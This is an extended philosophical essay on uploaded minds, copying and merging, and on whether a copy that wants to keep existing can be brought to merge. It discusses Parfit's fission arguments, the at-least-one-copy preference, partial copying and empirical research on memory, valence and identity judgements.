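Zohny and Savulescu discuss a patient with Parkinson's disease whose directive says that any treatment must preserve her personality. Electrical stimulation of her brain improves her movement but makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes the way she is. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that directives are poorly suited to such cases. A directive is even less help against Al, because his values are exactly those of the man who signed it, whereas the patient's family can at least argue that the treatment has distorted her values.

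Directives are more useful where no competent person objects. Albert could specify whether anyone may merge his file after his death, and with whom. He could require the operators to cancel a merger if his machine fails. Al will probably refuse to merge, so it is also worth Albert deciding in advance what Al will receive if he does.

Even a directive to separate a merged mind later might not resolve disputes between the merged mind and the original people. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a merged pair who turn back into the two original people for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants to take antidepressants, but one or both of the original people do not. Zohny and Savulescu see this as a conflict between three people's autonomy, which someone would have to resolve by weighing their interests. Similarly, Al might return for a few hours each week and ask to stay separate, while the merged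 mind wanted to continue. Albert's directive could record what he had hoped for, but he would have written it before Al or the merged mind existed.

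## Wanting at least one copy to survive

Al refuses to merge because he inherits Albert's wish in the form "I must continue". He might agree if he wanted only that at least one copy of the original identity survive, a more abstract wish that Sotala and Valpola describe. He could then merge with Bob's copy while Albert carried on as before.

Wanting at least one copy to survive differs from wanting to survive oneself and from wanting every copy to survive. The table shows which outcomes satisfy each wish, assuming that merging ends a mind.

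| Outcome | Albert: "I must continue" | Al: "I must continue" | "At least one of us must continue" | "Every copy must continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither merges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only Al merges | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Only Albert merges | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both merge | No | No | No | No |

When only one copy merges, the copies' wishes for their own survival conflict. Wanting at least one copy to survive removes the conflict because all the copies then want the same thing. Armstrong compared selfish copies to nationalists from different countries. Copies that want at least one of them to survive are more like nationalists from the same country, who may argue about tactics but want the same side to win.

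A mind that wanted every copy to continue would be even harder to merge than a selfish one. Albert could not send Al, or any later copy, to merge without going against his own wish, so copying would only give him more minds to protect. He might still want every copy to continue if he thought each copy's life was valuable in itself. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same conscious life many times would be many times as valuable as running it once, or only about as valuable. The second answer fits the at-least-one preference better. But Kent's imagined lives stay exactly alike from beginning to end, while Albert and Al start to differ almost at once, so someone who thinks an exact repetition adds no value could still value both of them.

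### What two copies have in common

Albert and Al are two minds, so "identity" in this preference cannot mean numerical identity. They could still share what Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, calls a type. He borrows the term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who noted that a page of English contains about twenty tokens of "the", although "the" is a single type of word. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript of *Hamlet* vanished long ago, but people can still read the play because each complete copy is a token of the same type. Walker thinks that a person is both a token, which is a particular body, and a type, which is a psychology that many bodies could carry. If a machine destroyed him and built a thousand replicas, the original token would be gone, but the type would have a thousand new tokens.

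In these terms, "I must continue" is a wish about a token, and wanting at least one copy to survive is a wish that a type should always have a token.

Walker uses a story about a stroke to show that people care about the type. Aliens warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and impair your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can build a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people he asked would rather the replica survived. Walker accepts that losing the original body is a real drawback. That would explain why someone might choose the replica in this case but refuse teletransportation to Mars, which saves only a few weeks in a spaceship. A mind could therefore want at least one copy to survive and also want to survive itself. The stronger the second wish, the more it would need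 to gain before agreeing to be the copy that merged.

The comparison with *Hamlet* is misleading in one respect. A paperback loses nothing when it burns because it has no experiences, but Al has experiences and may look forward to more of them, which a type cannot do.

It is also unclear how alike two minds must be to belong to one type. If they must match exactly, Albert and Al stop sharing a type as soon as one of them sees something the other does not, and nobody stays in one type for more than a moment. A looser standard avoids this, but someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

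### The argument from fission

Parfit argues that people who want to survive should really want something very close to what the at-least-one preference describes. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, compares two imagined operations. In the Single Case, surgeons destroy half of a person's brain and transplant the other half into a new body just like the old one. In the Double Case, they transplant both halves into separate bodies, and two people wake up, each with the original person's memories and character. The argument has six steps:

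1. A person would survive if surgeons transplanted the whole brain into another body.
2. A person can survive with half a brain, as some people do after a stroke.
3. So the person would survive in the Single Case, and the relation to the one who wakes up contains everything that matters in survival.
4. In the Double Case, the person has the same relation to each of the two who wake up, so each relation still contains everything that matters.
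5. The person cannot be identical to both, since they are two people, and nothing could make the person one of them rather than the other.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit concludes that what matters is that there will be "at least one living person" who is psychologically continuous with him, or who has enough of his brain, or both. He compares this to a community in which every birth produces twins and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. The parents naturally believe that each child must have a twin. When some mothers begin to have triplets, the parents might be alarmed that these children have no twins, but they would be wrong to worry, because a child needs at least one sibling and a triplet has two.

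People who think they are their bodies will reject step 1. Others may accept the argument about brains but deny that it applies to uploads. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel, who thinks that he is essentially his brain and that a replica's survival "would not be as good as my survival". Al has no part of Albert's brain, so Nagel would not be reassured. But if Albert believes he survived his own uploading, it would be odd for him to insist now that survival requires a brain.

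Other critics attack steps 4 and 5. Muñoz-Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, discusses two of them, Eric Olson and Harold Noonan. Noonan holds that a person cannot cease to exist merely because somebody else exists. So if the person with the left half of the brain existed before the operation in the case where the right half dies, he also existed before it in the case where both halves live. The same goes for the person with the right half. Since they are two people, two people must have shared one body before the operation, as on Lewis's account. Olson argues that Parfit's own assumptions commit Parfit to the same conclusion. If so, each person survives, and the Double Case no longer separates what matters from identity.

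This would be bad for Al, because if two people were there all along, he is one of them, and Albert's survival is no more a substitute for his than for Bob's. But Muñoz-Corcuera thinks very few people would accept that two people can share one body and mind before any division, and he advises anyone who believes identity matters to reject step 4 instead. He lists things that matter to him in his own survival, such as holidays with his wife, time with his children, his university post and walking through the city unrecognised. It is far from clear that both successors could have these after a fission.

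Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, had already accepted part of this. Both successors might want to write the same book, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. He thinks these problems could make division somewhat worse than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death. They arise because two people are trying to live one life, so most of them disappear if Al merges while Albert keeps the job and the marriage. Muñoz-Corcuera's examples are therefore a better argument against keeping every copy than against keeping one.

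Kent gives a reason for caution about Parfit's argument. Before the discovery of genetics, someone could reasonably have said that being a child's father was nothing more than acting and being treated as the father. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A science of consciousness might one day reveal a similar fact about identity, perhaps that a person can have only one successor. Nobody has found such a fact, so this does not refute Parfit, but a copy who merges because of his argument risks somebody finding one later.

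### The Branch-Line Case

The argument from fission is about what a person should want before dividing. Al has to decide afterwards, when he and Albert are already two minds, so his position is closer to Parfit's Branch-Line Case.

Parfit imagines that he has often travelled to Mars by teletransportation. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner records his body without destroying it, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days. His replica appears on a screen and tries to console him with the same thoughts Parfit recently used to console a dying friend. The replica, who has forty years left to live, loves Parfit's wife, will help bring up their children and will finish Parfit's book.

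Parfit, in *A Response*, contrasts two views of this prospect. On his own view, the dying man should regard it as "about as good as ordinary survival", because memory, character and the like connect him to his replica. On the more natural view, what matters is that soon nobody alive will be him, so his prospect is nearly as bad as ordinary death, though the replica may be some consolation. Parfit expects most people to take the natural view, and he admits he would find his own hard to believe. His arguments "stun" his concern for himself when he goes back over them, but the concern returns when he forgets them.

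It may be hard to believe for a good reason. Parfit's formula requires a future person who is psychologically continuous with the man on Earth as he is now. Before the scan, the future replica met this condition. The replica continues the man as he was when he entered the scanner, but he has since had thoughts and fears that the replica will never remember, so strictly speaking nobody will continue him as he is in his last days.

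*Fission and the Fear of Death*, a 2026 conference abstract, turns this difference into a test, under which a person survives in a later person if changes to the earlier one would reliably produce matching changes in the later one. If someone had altered one of Parfit's memories before the scan, the replica would have had the altered memory. Altering the same memory in the dying man would not affect the replica. By this test, the man who entered the scanner survives on Mars, but the man left on Earth does not, and he is right to fear his death.

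By this test, Albert's survival does not save Al once the copying is over. But merging differs from deletion under this test, because a change to Al's memories just before he merged would carry over to the merged mind. So Al might survive in the merged mind, though without the separate identity he may want to keep.

Parfit also points out that if dying with a replica is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than dying with a replica. Someone who accepted this could become more relaxed about ending as a copy, or gloomier about ordinary survival. Parfit thinks people who fully grasped it would care less about their own future. Al might then agree to merge because he cared less about survival, whether his own or Albert's.

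### Losing a copy and losing an evening

Parfit answers the problem of the last few days by comparing them with something people already accept. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *amnesia*, he describes sleeping pills that he has taken. Someone who takes such a pill may stay awake for an hour and remember nothing of the second half the next morning. During that half-hour, that person is continuous with his past but not with the person who will wake up in his bed. Parfit says that he is then on a "psychological branch-line", like the man with the damaged heart. Yet people who take these pills do not spend the half-hour dreading its end.

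Sotala and Valpola similarly suggest that uploads with a flexible sense of identity might regard the deletion of one copy as no different from brief amnesia. Hanson makes much the same point with his comparison to a forgotten party.

Whether this comparison should reassure Al depends on what he wants. If he cares only about memories, traits and plans, he loses about as much when he is deleted after half an hour as the man who takes the pill loses overnight. If he cares about the continued existence of one particular brain or running program, he loses everything, while the man loses only his memory of half an hour. The two cases also differ on the test in *Fission and the Fear of Death*. If a surgeon changed the man's taste in music during the forgotten half-hour, the man would wake up with the new taste, but nothing done to Al would change Albert. So the comparison describes how a copy's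 end would seem to a mind that wants at least one copy to survive, but it gives a mind without that preference little reason to adopt it.

### One day or ten years

The longer Al and Albert live apart, the less Albert's survival can make up for losing Al. Suppose that every month each of them loses 1% of his remaining memories, traits and plans and replaces them with new ones. After one day, Albert still shares about 99.9% of Al's memories, traits and plans. After ten years, each has kept only about 30% of those he had when the copy was made (0.99^120 ≈ 0.3). If each lost them at random, independently of the other, Albert would then share about 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of Al's current ones.

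That figure is probably too low, since both men would tend to keep the same things, such as their native language and their temperament. But by then Al might have a wife whom Albert has never met, and Albert's survival would not give her back her husband. Walker similarly says he would be more upset if a thief took the copy of *Hamlet* he had owned since he was a student than one he had bought yesterday, although the play is the same.

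Whether Al will merge depends on exactly how he understands this preference. He may want somebody to continue the mind that existed at the time of copying. Albert still does that after ten years, so Al can merge without going against his wish, but to want only this he would have to be strangely indifferent to his whole life since then. Or he may want somebody to continue him as he is now. Albert satisfies that wish on the first day but not after ten years, and by then Al will refuse to merge almost as firmly as a selfish copy would.

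Al can solve this by making a new copy of himself shortly before he merges. If he makes it in the morning and merges in the afternoon, the new copy can go home to his wife with all but a few hours of his memories. How much he loses depends on the time since the most recent copy. *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes a proposal by Carl Shulman with a similar timetable. Groups of copies that share an aim would agree to be deleted after a short period of work, and a fresh copy from the same saved state would replace each one. Shulman wants to stop their values drifting apart, but the schedule would also limit how much each copy lost when it was deleted.

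### When both volunteer or both wait

Two copies with the at-least-one preference want the same outcome but can still fail to get it. If Albert and Al each assume that the other will stay behind, both may volunteer for separate mergers, leaving nobody with their identity. If each waits for the other to volunteer, nobody merges. Identical minds in identical situations are especially likely to fail this way because they make the same choice.

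Choosing at random does not help much. Suppose that they gain 20 if exactly one of them merges, lose 1,000 if both do, and gain nothing if neither does. (These numbers are again invented.) If each volunteers independently with probability *p*, the expected value is

20 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*² = 40*p* − 1,040*p*².

The best they can do is volunteer about 2% of the time, which makes the plan worth only about 0.4. If they agreed that the mind on the new machine would merge, the plan would be worth the full 20.

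They could also toss a coin, with heads for Albert and tails for Al, but both would have to see the same toss. If each tossed his own coin and volunteered on heads, both might volunteer. With identical emulations, separate tosses might always match, because a computer could give both the same supposedly random numbers. Kent assumes this in his thought experiment, where every emulation of a person draws on one prepared list and sees the same outcome whenever chance is involved.

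An agreement made before the copying is therefore the simplest solution, and here it should hold. Unlike a selfish copy, a copy who wants at least one copy to survive has no reason to break his promise when he learns that he must merge, because he still wants the agreed outcome.

If the copies also have some self-directed preference, each will hope the other goes. They are then in the same position as Parfit's successors who are torn between duty and desire, although their disagreement may be mild enough to settle with a coin toss.

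### Spare copies

Even if Al wants only that at least one copy survive, he has a reason not to merge, because he is a backup in case Albert is destroyed. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and these risks are independent. The chance that both are destroyed that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If Al merges and leaves Albert as the only copy, the chance that nobody with their identity is left at the end of the year rises to 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher.

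If the end of the last copy counts as a loss of 1,000, merging one of two copies adds an expected loss of 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.0001), or 9.9. Al should still merge if the merged mind's help is worth 20, but not if it is worth only 5. With three copies, merging one raises the chance of losing everyone from one in a million to one in 10,000, which adds an expected loss of only about 0.1. A mind that wants at least one copy to survive should therefore keep more than one.

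Spare copies give much less protection if the same accident can destroy them all. Suppose half of each copy's 1% risk comes from a fire in the building where both machines stand. Then both copies are lost about once in 200 times, rather than once in 10,000 if the risks were independent. A third machine in the same building would hardly reduce that risk, but keeping one copy in a second building would.

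Replacing lost copies matters even more over a long period. A lone copy with a 1% annual risk of loss has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years. With two copies and no replacements, the chance that at least one lasts is about 84%. If the survivor always makes a new copy by the end of the year, that chance rises to about 99.5%.

A stored file might also serve as a spare. Parfit imagines storing a new blueprint of himself before each walk across Manhattan, in case he is fatally stabbed on the way. Walker imagines a piano crushing his robot body, after which someone gets a new body from the closet and loads his backup. Both would lose any memories formed since the last recording. A file also has no experiences, so it satisfies the at-least-one preference only if somebody will eventually run it. Al should want to know who that is before he relies on the file, especially if the merger removes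 the only other person who would notice that Albert was gone.

### A survivor who changes

Al may agree to merge because Albert will continue, but Albert will change. Forty years later, Albert may have forgotten most of the life they shared and come to despise the ambitions they had then. He still satisfies Al's wish for a copy to survive if that wish is for psychological continuity, but perhaps not if it is for strong connectedness.

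Al can't reasonably ask for much more from a copy than he would get by surviving himself. He would also have changed in forty years, perhaps just as much, and he would not have regarded that as failing to survive. If he wants a mind that never changes, he should prefer a file that nobody runs, which would keep every trait he has today but would not give anyone a life.

Albert could also stop wanting at least one copy to survive, or decide to merge himself. Al will already have kept his side of the bargain and can do nothing about it. They could agree beforehand that the last remaining copy may merge only after making another, which would be a small burden on Albert if copying is easy. But by the time Albert has to honour the agreement, his values may have changed, and he may not see why he should keep an old self going. Al could protect himself by leaving a file with someone else, with instructions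 to run it if Albert ever merges or dies.

### How people judge their duplicates

Whether people would feel this way about copies can partly be tested. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports five online experiments about duplication. In one, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, then said who they believed was them at the end: the original, the copy, both or neither. Some read that the original stayed alive, and others that the scientists killed the original just before the copy woke up. Some also read a description of waking up as the copy and feeling that they had switched bodies.

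When the original lived and there was no such description, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both, and nobody chose only the copy. When the original died, still without the description, 11% chose the copy and 13% chose both. So about three quarters did not think they were the copy, even when it was the only one left alive. This is a problem for the at-least-one preference, since most participants would presumably not regard a surviving copy as preserving their identity.

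But the answers shifted easily. In a second experiment, where the original always died, 29% of those who read the full description chose the copy and 32% chose both. Al would not need such a description, because he would know what it is like to wake up as the copy. People in his position may therefore identify with the copy much more readily than people who imagine the procedure from outside, which would help explain why Al thinks his own survival matters.

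In a third experiment, 32% of the 176 people who had read the full description at first chose the copy, but only 16% did so after the scientists revived the original. Among those who had first chosen the copy, 41% switched to both, 34% stayed with the copy and 23% switched to the original. De Freitas and Rips take the switches to the original as evidence that people think of a person as a single individual, and that the original and the copy compete to be that individual. They acknowledge that this explanation fits less well with the larger group who switched to both.

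People answer differently when neither candidate is the original. In the fourth experiment, a man called Derek steps into a teletransporter, leaving his house empty, and one person steps out at a friend's house and another at a relative's. Asked who is Derek, 62% of participants chose both. In a separate group asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% chose both. De Freitas and Rips also describe an earlier study by Weaver and Turri, in which 70% thought Derek was in both places in a similar story. People may be more willing to treat either copy as a continuation if an upload's file is loaded onto two new machines than if one mind stays on the old machine.

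People may say they would be both copies without being able to imagine it. In the fifth experiment, participants imagined that they themselves had arrived at the two houses, and rated how far they agreed that they existed at both at the same time. The average rating was 71 out of 100, and 78 among those who had first tried to imagine experiencing both houses at once. Only 26% of those who had tried this said they had imagined two consciousnesses. The rest had imagined a single one, for example flipping between the houses or watching them on a split screen. The results need some caution because 91 of the 299 people recruited failed a simple comprehension check and were excluded.

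Judgements about who is who may also be a poor guide to what people want. In another study that De Freitas and Rips describe, Woike and colleagues told people that they would split into two copies and asked how they would divide $100,000 between them. Most divided it equally. This suggests that they cared about both copies, or perhaps only that they thought an equal split was fair, but it doesn't show whether they wanted at least one copy to survive or every copy to survive. A better test would ask how much people would pay to raise the number of surviving copies from none to one, and from one to two. Someone who wants at least one copy to survive should pay far more for the first copy than for the second, and should value the second mainly as a spare.

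## Copying only part of a mind and leaving its preferences behind

A wish that at least one copy survive helps only a mind that has it, and Albert does not. Sotala and Valpola also suggest copying only part of a mind, so that its preferences do not carry over. Albert could go on wanting exactly what he wants now, and nothing in the copied part would object to merging. Their suggestion takes up a single sentence and could mean at least three things:

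- **Memory transfer:** someone copies Albert's memories and skills into Bob's mind.
- **A copy without preferences:** the copy has everything in Albert's mind except what he wants, likes and cares about.
- **An edited copy:** the copy keeps all of Albert's preferences except the wish "I must continue".

### Who is left to refuse

In a memory transfer, Bob's mind gains information from Albert's, as a pupil's does from a teacher's, only much faster. The transfer creates no new person, such as Al, who could refuse, consent or come to harm. Albert has to agree because the memories are his, and Bob because the transfer alters his mind. Sotala and Valpola imagine public repositories of such memories. Some people would contribute out of generosity, some to spread an ideology, and some in the hope of becoming immortal, because they believe a person lives on wherever their memories do.

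A running copy of Albert without his preferences would know everything he knows and want nothing. It could neither refuse to merge nor consent, because consenting means finding an offer acceptable, and it would find nothing more acceptable than anything else. Whether it could be harmed depends on what suffering is. If pain is bad only because the sufferer wants it to stop, a mind without wants might not suffer. But if it did suffer, nobody would find out, since it would never ask for help or try to get away. The safest course is never to run the copy and to combine its stored file directly with Bob's.

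The edited copy is a person by any ordinary standard. He loves the people Albert loves, feels pain, and can agree or refuse to merge. He might still refuse, because people also want to survive to achieve other things. If he wants to finish Albert's book on inflation, he will refuse a merger that would leave it unfinished and may accept one that would lead to its completion. He may also object because of his values, his privacy or his wish for a separate mental life. The edit removes only the objection about identity, perhaps only temporarily. If the wish to survive grows out of ordinary fears and attachments, a copy who still has those could develop it again.

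### Remembering someone else's experience

A memory transfer has to give Bob more than he could get by reading Albert's notes. That could be what Parfit calls quasi-memory, or q-memory. If Bob q-remembered a lecture that Albert once gave, he would seem to remember giving it, with the dry mouth and the question he couldn't answer, rather than just knowing that Albert gave it. Parfit borrows a phrase from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker and says that the experience comes back "from the inside".

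Parfit thinks Bob could remember giving the lecture without believing that he gave it, though this may seem impossible. An apparent memory is of somebody having an experience, and people assume that they were that person because all their memories so far have been their own. If Bob knew that he also had Albert's memories, he would be more careful, and would think "someone did that, probably I" instead of "I did that". He might be sure that he q-remembered a piece of music but unsure whether he had ever heard it. He could recognise Albert's colleagues without having met them, and even act as a kind of witness to an accident he never saw.

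Unlike notes on a shelf, Albert's economics could come to Bob's mind unprompted while he was thinking about physics.

The philosopher Marya Schechtman, in *Personhood and Personal Identity* (1990), doubts that memories can move between people intact, since much of a memory's content depends on the rest of its owner's life. Suppose Bob receives Albert's memory of getting married. If it includes the feeling that the bride is his own wife, Bob has a delusion until he corrects it. Without that feeling, he has only a scene with a stranger in a white dress, which is not what Albert remembers.

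Her objection matters less for the knowledge Bob most wants, because a theorem means much the same to anyone who understands it. It matters a great deal for memories of weddings, quarrels and funerals, because more personal memories seem harder to separate from what their owner cares about.

### What a chess player knows

Sotala and Valpola suggest that copying part of a brain might transfer memories and skills without transferring *all* the desires and preferences. They leave open whether a partial copy could exclude values and goals entirely.

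Suppose that Albert is also a strong chess player and Bob is a beginner. Albert's wish to win seems easy to leave out of a copy, because he can lose to a child on purpose without forgetting how to play. But his evaluations of positions are part of how he sees the board. He can tell at a glance that one position is better than another, and most bad moves never occur to him. A copy of his skill without these evaluations would contain little more than the rules of chess.

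The evaluations can still count as knowledge, because the rules of chess set the goal. "This position is better for White" means roughly that White is more likely to win from it, and someone who wanted White to lose could use the same judgement. Bob could therefore receive Albert's ability to judge positions without gaining any desire to play.

Most skills can't be copied without copying some preferences too. An experienced editor feels that a sentence is clumsy, and a good doctor senses when another operation would not be worth the pain. No rule book defines their goals, so copying their judgement would mean copying part of what they value. The same goes for Albert's sense of which economic problems are interesting. If the technicians removed it as a mere preference, Bob might know enough to notice a connection with physics but never be curious enough to look.

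Leaving out every preference would spoil much of the skill, but leaving out only "I must continue" would be enough to remove the barrier to merging, and no skill in economics or chess seems to depend on that preference.

### Changing how a memory feels

Some of the best evidence that a brain can keep a memory while its emotional value changes comes from mice. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) modified male mice so that cells active during one experience would later respond to blue light. In some mice they labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that represents places and situations. In others they labelled cells in the basolateral amygdala, which helps attach fear or reward to those places and situations.

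The mice first received electric shocks to the feet in a particular cage. Two days later they avoided any part of a test chamber where the light reactivated the labelled cells. The researchers then reactivated the same cells while each mouse spent time with two females. After another two days, the 16 mice with labelled hippocampal cells were more drawn to the light than control mice, while the 19 with labelled amygdala cells were not. The switch also worked when mice met females first and received shocks later. When mice from the first experiment returned to the cage where they had been shocked, those with labelled hippocampal cells froze less than before, although they had not been there since the shocks.

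Redondo and colleagues also found that, after the switch, the hippocampal cells activated fewer of the amygdala cells from the original experience, but about as many amygdala cells in total as before. This suggests that the memory of the place had stayed where it was and become linked to a different emotional response.

That result is encouraging for partial copying but falls short of what it requires. The mice's response to a place changed, perhaps because they now expected something different there, but they presumably still disliked shocks and liked females. A man who once fell ill at a restaurant and has since had ten good meals there has changed in much the same way, and he still does not want to be ill.

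Researchers also disagree about whether the hippocampus in general stores what something is separately from whether it is good. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active while mice learned to associate a compartment with cocaine. The mice stopped preferring the compartment, although it apparently remained familiar to them, and they could still learn new preferences. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (Mohanta and Tye, 2025) discusses six experiments by Biane and colleagues on another part of the hippocampus. Cells there distinguished one stimulus from another, but the share that tracked good and bad in general was no higher than chance.

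By contrast, Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, found partly separate groups of hippocampal cells for good and bad experiences. According to Colón and colleagues, the groups differed in the activity of more than 1,000 genes and in how they connected to other regions, and a smaller third group responded to both kinds of experience. The results may conflict with Biane's because his recordings follow cells over seconds or minutes, while Shpokayte's labelling reflects hours of activity. If Shpokayte and colleagues are right, some memories are stored from the start in cells that mark them as good or bad. A technician could not remove that value by leaving out one region and would have to rewrite the memory itself.

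In people, the most direct attempts have used propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. In several studies from one laboratory, volunteers who took it around the time they recalled a frightening association later showed less fear but still knew the facts, which is very close to what a memory transfer would require. But when Bos, Beckers and Kindt tried again in the same laboratory with 44 participants, they did not reduce the participants' fear (*Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, 2014). *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017) and *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) report further failures. The volunteers in these last two studies had learned the fear only weakly, so neither study refutes the effect, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

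### Patients who know but do not value

*Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* describes an earlier study in which people with brain damage were given a signal before something unpleasant. Patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides could say that the signal came before the unpleasant event, but their skin showed no sign of fear when it appeared. Patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides showed the fear but couldn't say what the signal was followed by.

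Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, affects choices more broadly. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes the two most famous patients. Phineas Gage, injured in the nineteenth century, kept his memory but would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles. A later patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat, driving to restaurants to see how busy each was, and still fail to choose. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that such patients can keep their abstract social knowledge while making disastrous decisions in their own lives.

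Closer tests suggest that the patients in these cases still have preferences, even though they seem to have kept only their knowledge. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, studied 13 patients with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The researchers tested whether people's preferences were transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each of the 13 patients was tested once in each category, and none of these 39 tests showed a significant departure from transitive preferences. The patients changed their minds more often than the other participants, but they still chose according to what they liked.

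*Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* reports the similarly surprising finding that patients with ventromedial damage rated artworks consistently. Their ratings of how much they liked each work matched healthy people's less well than other patients' ratings did, but their brightness ratings matched closely. Damage to this area seems to make valuing less steady or less typical without abolishing it.

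Losing memory can disturb preferences too. Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, found that 31 patients with epilepsy and a damaged hippocampus chose less consistently between candy bars than 30 patients with another form of epilepsy and 30 healthy people. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, found that patients with amnesia were much slower than healthy people at choosing between familiar foods, and somewhat more erratic. The patients had no such trouble judging whether a cloud of dots was mostly blue or yellow. People may partly work out what they want by drawing on memory when they choose, so a mind that received Albert's memories might use them to reach some of his preferences.

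In individual cases, preferences have both survived memory loss and disappeared with it. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes Andrea, a 58-year-old man who lost the memory of his past and had trouble recognising food, but still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Another patient, who had been a heavy smoker, stopped smoking as soon as he lost his memory, so his craving apparently depended on it.

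All this evidence comes from lesions, drugs and light, which are crude tools compared with software that could copy a whole mind. It suggests that knowledge and preference are partly separate in the brain, with many connections between them. Better tools might cut those connections one by one, but someone would first have to know which ones carried Albert's skill and which carried his wishes.

### Which losses make someone a different person

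Without Albert's preferences, the copied part may also no longer be Albert in any sense that people care about. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on how people judge the loss of different parts of a mind. Participants thought moral traits were the most essential to identity. Memories ranked lower, especially those without emotional or personal content, and perception ranked lowest.

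Strohminger and Nichols followed this up in 2015 by asking 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character made patients seem most like a different person, and memory loss had no measurable effect. In a 2017 study by Larisa Heiphetz, Strohminger and Liane Young, participants thought that losing their memories or widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, would change who they were more than losing ordinary preferences would.

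Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that such answers may be about similarity. Children might say that their mother with dementia is "not the same person", but they don't conclude that a stranger has replaced her. This is a good objection to using the studies as evidence about numerical identity, though the studies still show what people would miss.

If these judgements are a guide, a memory transfer carries little of what others would recognise as Albert, because it leaves out his conscience. The edited copy would lose almost nothing they would notice, and his family could talk to the copy for an hour without suspecting that it no longer minded ceasing to exist. However, none of the three studies tested the loss of the wish to go on existing, and Albert may think that wish is far more central to himself than his family would.

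### Less conflict, but less of a merger

Copying less of Albert leaves less of a mind that could refuse the merger, but it also makes the result less of a merger. If only his memories are transferred, nobody except perhaps Bob objects on grounds of identity, and the result is still Bob, with Albert's memories added. The edited copy would bring nearly all of Albert into the merged mind, but making it would create somebody very like Albert, whose existence the merger might end.

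How much this matters depends on why people want to merge. If Albert and Bob want to combine their knowledge of economics and physics, they could exchange memories. Each would then know both subjects, both would still exist, and neither would need a copy. Sotala and Valpola also describe a gentler version, in which a light link between a teacher and a student passes knowledge gradually.

Leaving out preferences defeats the purpose of a merger meant to create trust. If the mind devoted to Finland's economy contributed only its knowledge to a merger with the one devoted to Sweden's, the merged mind would know a lot about Finland but still be loyal to Sweden. The Finnish mind would have given a rival its secrets and received no commitment in return. An edited copy would work better because it would lack only the wish for its own survival and would bring its love of Finland into the merger.

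Memory transfer also raises a question about Bob's identity. He keeps his brain, body and own memories, so on most theories he survives. But if the value of Albert's experiences came with the memories, Bob might avoid a street where Albert was once attacked, or grieve for a woman he never met. Someone who agreed to learn economics might reasonably feel that this was more than he had agreed to.

The effect grows with the number of donors. If Bob took in the entire remembered lives of ten people his own age, only one in eleven of the days he could remember would be his own. Parfit writes in a related footnote that people can sort their memories into lives because the experiences they remember follow single, separate paths through space and time. If the paths formed a tangled network, he suggests, assigning the memories to lasting persons would no longer be useful. Sotala and Valpola likewise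 expect the borders of identity to fade if many minds absorb one another's memories, until almost all knowledge is shared and only core preferences distinguish one mind from another.

Bob could avoid most of this by taking only what he needs and labeling each memory to show whose it was. A mind strongly attached to its identity might then accept Albert's knowledge of economics but not his childhood memories.

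### Making a copy that will agree

Another objection is that the edited copy's agreement does not count as consent. Albert knows that an ordinary copy would refuse, so he has the technicians remove the wish that would make it refuse before he asks. Similarly, a doctor would not obtain consent by drugging a patient until he no longer cared what happened to him and then handing him a consent form.

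One difference is that the patient existed before the doctor drugged him and had a wish that the doctor overrode. The technicians would also override a wish if they edited Al after he had woken up and refused. If they edit the file before waking the copy, no mind loses a wish it had, because the copy begins life without it, as Albert began life without a wish to be a monk.

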